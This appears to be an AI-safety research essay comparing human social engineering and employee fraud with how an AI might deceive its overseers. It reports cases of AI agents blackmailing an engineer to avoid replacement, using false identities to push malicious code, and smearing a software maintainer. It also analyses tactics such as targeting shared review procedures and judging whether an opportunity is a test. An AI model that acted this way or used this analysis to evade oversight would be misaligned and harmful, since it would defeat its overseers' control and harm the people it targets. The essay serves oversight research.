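In the human experiments, researching the target helped most when the attacker used it to choose a false identity, such as a student's friend in the Indiana University experiment. An overseer normally knows which model wrote an answer, so the model can't get this benefit by learning who the overseer's friends are. The model also doesn't have to answer security questions, so it has no use for anything like the Social Security numbers that Hewlett-Packard's contractors used.

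The rest of the AI's task is closer to ordinary persuasion. It has to make its work look honest and its explanations sound right. In arguments between strangers, having personal information in advance added very little, so information about individuals should help the AI less than it helps a human attacker. Information about the organisation may remain more useful, because the AI's explanations still have to fit what the overseers know about their own systems.

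### Several reviewers and repeated contact

A phisher often needs to fool only one careless clerk, but an AI developer can have several people and automated checks examine the same piece of work. For example, if three reviewers must all approve the work and each independently has a 50% chance of missing a deception, the deception gets through 12.5% of the time.

If the AI learned something about one reviewer that raised that person's chance of missing the deception to 80%, the overall rate would rise to 20%. If it learned something about the reviewers' shared procedures that raised each person's chance to only 65%, the overall rate would rise to 27%, because the smaller increase would apply to all three reviewers.

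The example assumes that every reviewer can block the work. If one senior person can overrule the rest, facts about that person become much more valuable. In a similar case, Yuzuk's phone company believed that one sympathetic employee had let a caller past the password. Automated checks make this kind of research less valuable because they have no personal details for an AI to discover.

Repeated contact could make information about individuals easier to get. A model that worked with the same people for months might learn about them through conversation, as romance scammers do, if its software kept notes between sessions.

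Overseers also learn about the model, and they have advantages that a scammer's victim lacks. They can save every answer, compare answers given to different people, and put the same model through the same situation a thousand times. It's unclear whether the model or its overseers gain more from learning about the other. A long record of good behaviour is only weak reassurance, because a scheming model would behave well on purpose.

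### What a model may have read in training

Human attackers have to spend time or money researching their targets, but a model may have absorbed much of the relevant information during training. Carlsmith points out that training data already includes a great deal about machine learning and how developers train language models. Developers could leave some of this out, but the model may need it for its work, and a more capable model is better at inferring the missing information from what remains.

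He is less sure that models learn facts about their own particular situation this way, but some will need such facts to be useful. An assistant that answers someone's email and schedules their appointments needs information about who that person is, what time it is, and what is happening at work.

This makes organisational information easy for an AI to get, at least if the developer has published its methods. Information about individuals is patchier. A well-known researcher may have left hundreds of pages online, while a contractor who grades answers may have left nothing. The model's information can also be out of date, and phishers' experience suggests that a wrong detail can be worse than no detail.

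A company can hinder phishers by hiding its staff directory, because they have to find that information before they can use it. Hiding a published testing method from a model that has already read about it has no effect. A developer can still withhold information it has never published, such as which of today's tasks are tests.

### When one failure can end the attempt

A human caller can keep trying after many failed calls. An AI may get only one attempt, because a developer that catches it in a serious deception can retrain it or shut it down. That attempt would have to be much more likely to work than a single phone call, so information about the target is more valuable to the AI.

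The most valuable fact might be whether an apparent opportunity is real. Suppose that it is genuine with probability *q* and is otherwise a test. If a genuine opportunity would bring a gain of *G* and falling for a test would cost *L*, an AI that weighs the two should act only if

*q* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If the loss is 99 times the gain, the AI has to be more than 99% sure that an opportunity is real before acting on it. Carlsmith suggests making real opportunities harder to tell from traps, which would keep the AI's confidence, *q*, below that threshold. The AI could seldom work out whether an opportunity is a test from an overseer's hobbies or colleagues, because that depends on how the developer runs its tests. The formula also assumes that acting on a real opportunity always succeeds. If it might fail, the AI would have to be even more certain.

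So a lack of information could stop an AI from trying to deceive its overseers at all. That would prevent harm in the meantime, but the overseers would see nothing wrong and might mistake the AI's caution for good intentions.

### The employee who commits fraud

An employee who steals from their employer may be a better comparison than a phisher. They work under their own name, hide only the theft, and deal with the same colleagues and controls every day. They also risk losing their job if caught. Employers dismissed 68% of the perpetrators in *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' report on 2,402 cases that its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

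| Length of service | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Under 1 year** | 10% | $50,000 |
| **1–5 years** | 45% | $100,000 |
| **6–10 years** | 23% | $138,000 |
| **Over 10 years** | 21% | $200,000 |

The median loss is four times as high for the longest-serving group as for the newest. One explanation is that people who have worked somewhere for a decade know which payments nobody checks. That would be information about the organisation that a phisher could not easily get.

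But long service also brings promotion, and losses differ more by rank than by length of service. Median losses were $50,000 for ordinary employees, $125,000 for managers, and $475,000 for owners and executives. An executive may steal more because they can approve larger payments, not because they know more about the controls. Recent hires have also had less time to steal. The typical fraud by an owner or executive lasted 23 months, and someone who joined eight months ago can't have been stealing for that long. To isolate the effect of knowledge, researchers would have to compare people with the same authority who had been stealing for the same length of time.

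The shares of cases can't tell us how likely each group is to steal unless we also know how many honest employees have served equally long. The report also includes only discovered frauds, so if experienced employees are better at hiding theft, the most successful thieves are missing from it.

Other findings suggest that controls limit insiders more than individual colleagues do. According to ACFE, more than half of the frauds happened because the organisation lacked a control or because somebody overrode one. People who acted alone caused a median loss of $55,000, compared with $324,000 for groups of three or more. ACFE thinks this is partly because groups are better at getting round controls. Colleagues still matter, since their tips uncovered roughly a quarter of all cases (tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and employees supplied 55% of the tips).

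Most of the perpetrators (88%) had no known fraud charge or conviction, so their records gave employers little warning. If we assume for illustration that 99% of honest employees also have none, a clean record lowers the odds that someone is a fraudster by only about 11%. An AI's overseers can do better than a background check because they can run their own tests, but only if the AI can't tell it is being tested.

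### Blackmail with a fact from the mailbox

AI systems have already used information about people against them, although not quite in the way the analogy describes. In a 2025 test, the AI developer Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's email. The model learned from the emails that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair (Fortune, 2025). The testers also prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions.

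Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of test runs even when the emails described its replacement as more capable and as having the same values, according to Anthropic's account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the replacement had different values. Willison notes in *Agentic Misalignment* that Anthropic later tested 16 models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say in *Teaching Claude Why* that models from across the industry sometimes took seriously harmful actions in these fictional dilemmas.

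The affair is individual information, and this kind of blackmail would be impossible without it. But the model did no research, because the testers had given it the fact. Blackmail also isn't deception, since the threat works only if the secret is true.

More importantly, the experiment measured how often models tried blackmail, not how often it worked, since no real engineer had to decide whether to give in. The rate of attempts also varied widely between models given the same kind of information. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports that Opus 4 tried blackmail up to 96% of the time in this type of test, while Claude models since Haiku 4.5, which were trained differently, have never done so.

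Those later scores may not carry over to other situations. Anthropic found that training on prompts very like the test could greatly reduce blackmail without improving results on a separate assessment of the model's behaviour. The later *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) also describes models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers, none of which obviously requires a personal secret.

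The experiment's main lesson for AI deception is about access to information. An assistant that reads a company's email will come across personal facts while doing its job, much as an employee would, so it may not need to research its targets separately.

### False identities and a software maintainer

A more recent case involved real people. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that agents had acted against outsiders during a cybersecurity evaluation. An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps without a person directing each one. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Nine of the 10 used Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was used in 43 runs in total.

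In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. It then used several invented identities to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

This was ordinary social engineering, including reconnaissance and pretexts, so the human evidence applies to it fairly directly. An AI may need a false identity with strangers, though it doesn't need one with its overseers. The failure is only weak evidence that the research was useless, because even if the research had raised the chance of success from 1% to 10%, refusal would still have been by far the most likely result.

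The case also shows how overseers can miss something without anyone deceiving them. The unsanctioned activity began on July 25, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on July 28. AISI says it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. As with the help desk that allegedly skipped its identity check, a missing control may have mattered more than anything the agent knew. Staff stopped every run within about an hour of the alert, and no information about the maintainer could have helped the agent prevent that.

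AISI advises caution in interpreting the incident. It had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and it hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules, although similar behaviour occurred without that fault. AISI also doesn't know how far the agent understood that the people were real. If the agent thought they were part of the exercise, its behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do to people it recognised as its overseers.

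### An attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, another agent researched a maintainer who had rejected its proposed change. The maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, is a volunteer who works on matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. The project requires every contribution to involve a human who understands the code. The agent responded to the rejection by publishing an article that accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity.

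In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says the agent searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, looked up personal information about him, and presented invented details as facts. He thinks it was trying to shame him into accepting its code. The attempt failed, and the agent later published an apology.

The agent had plenty of information about one maintainer, some of it wrong, and used it openly, under its own name, in an article about the maintainer's character. But the obstacle was a project rule that required a human, and the article couldn't meet that requirement. It might have worked on a more anxious person with the power to make an exception.

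The agent may not have acted alone. Its operator came forward anonymously and denied having directed the attack or read it before publication. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI. The agent's personality file, which the operator shared, included an instruction not to back down when it was right. Even if the agent acted alone, it may have been following that instruction rather than pursuing a hidden aim.

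The operator also left the agent running for six days after the article appeared. So one detected failure doesn't always end an AI's chances to deceive, and agents whose operators don't watch them closely may get as many attempts as a persistent caller.

### Which kind of knowledge is likelier to matter?

Based on this comparison, knowledge of the organisation probably matters more than knowledge of individuals when an AI deceives its overseers. It would help the AI work out things such as which behaviour training rewards and which situations are tests, and it applies to every reviewer at once. Knowledge of individuals would matter more where one person can waive the rules, where the same people work with a model for a long time, or where the model makes threats.

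This is a weak conclusion, perhaps enough to decide which safeguard to study first but not enough to rely on one. The human experiments haven't shown whether organisational or individual tailoring works better, and the figures on employee fraud don't measure knowledge. The blackmail test had no real victim, and the two agents on the open internet put pressure on outsiders. None of the three AI cases measured whether an AI could mislead the people responsible for it about its aims. Public cases are also a biased sample, because successful deception of this kind would go unreported.

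A controlled experiment could test the conclusion more directly. Researchers would instruct one model to hide a harmless flaw in its work and give it facts about the review procedure, facts about the reviewer, both or neither. Reviewers who had agreed to join an oversight study would then check a mix of sound and flawed work. If the flaw got past 10% of reviewers when the model had no facts and 20% when it had them, about 200 reviews of flawed work per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because the researchers would supply the motive, the experiment would show which facts help an AI deceive, but not how often an AI would choose to.
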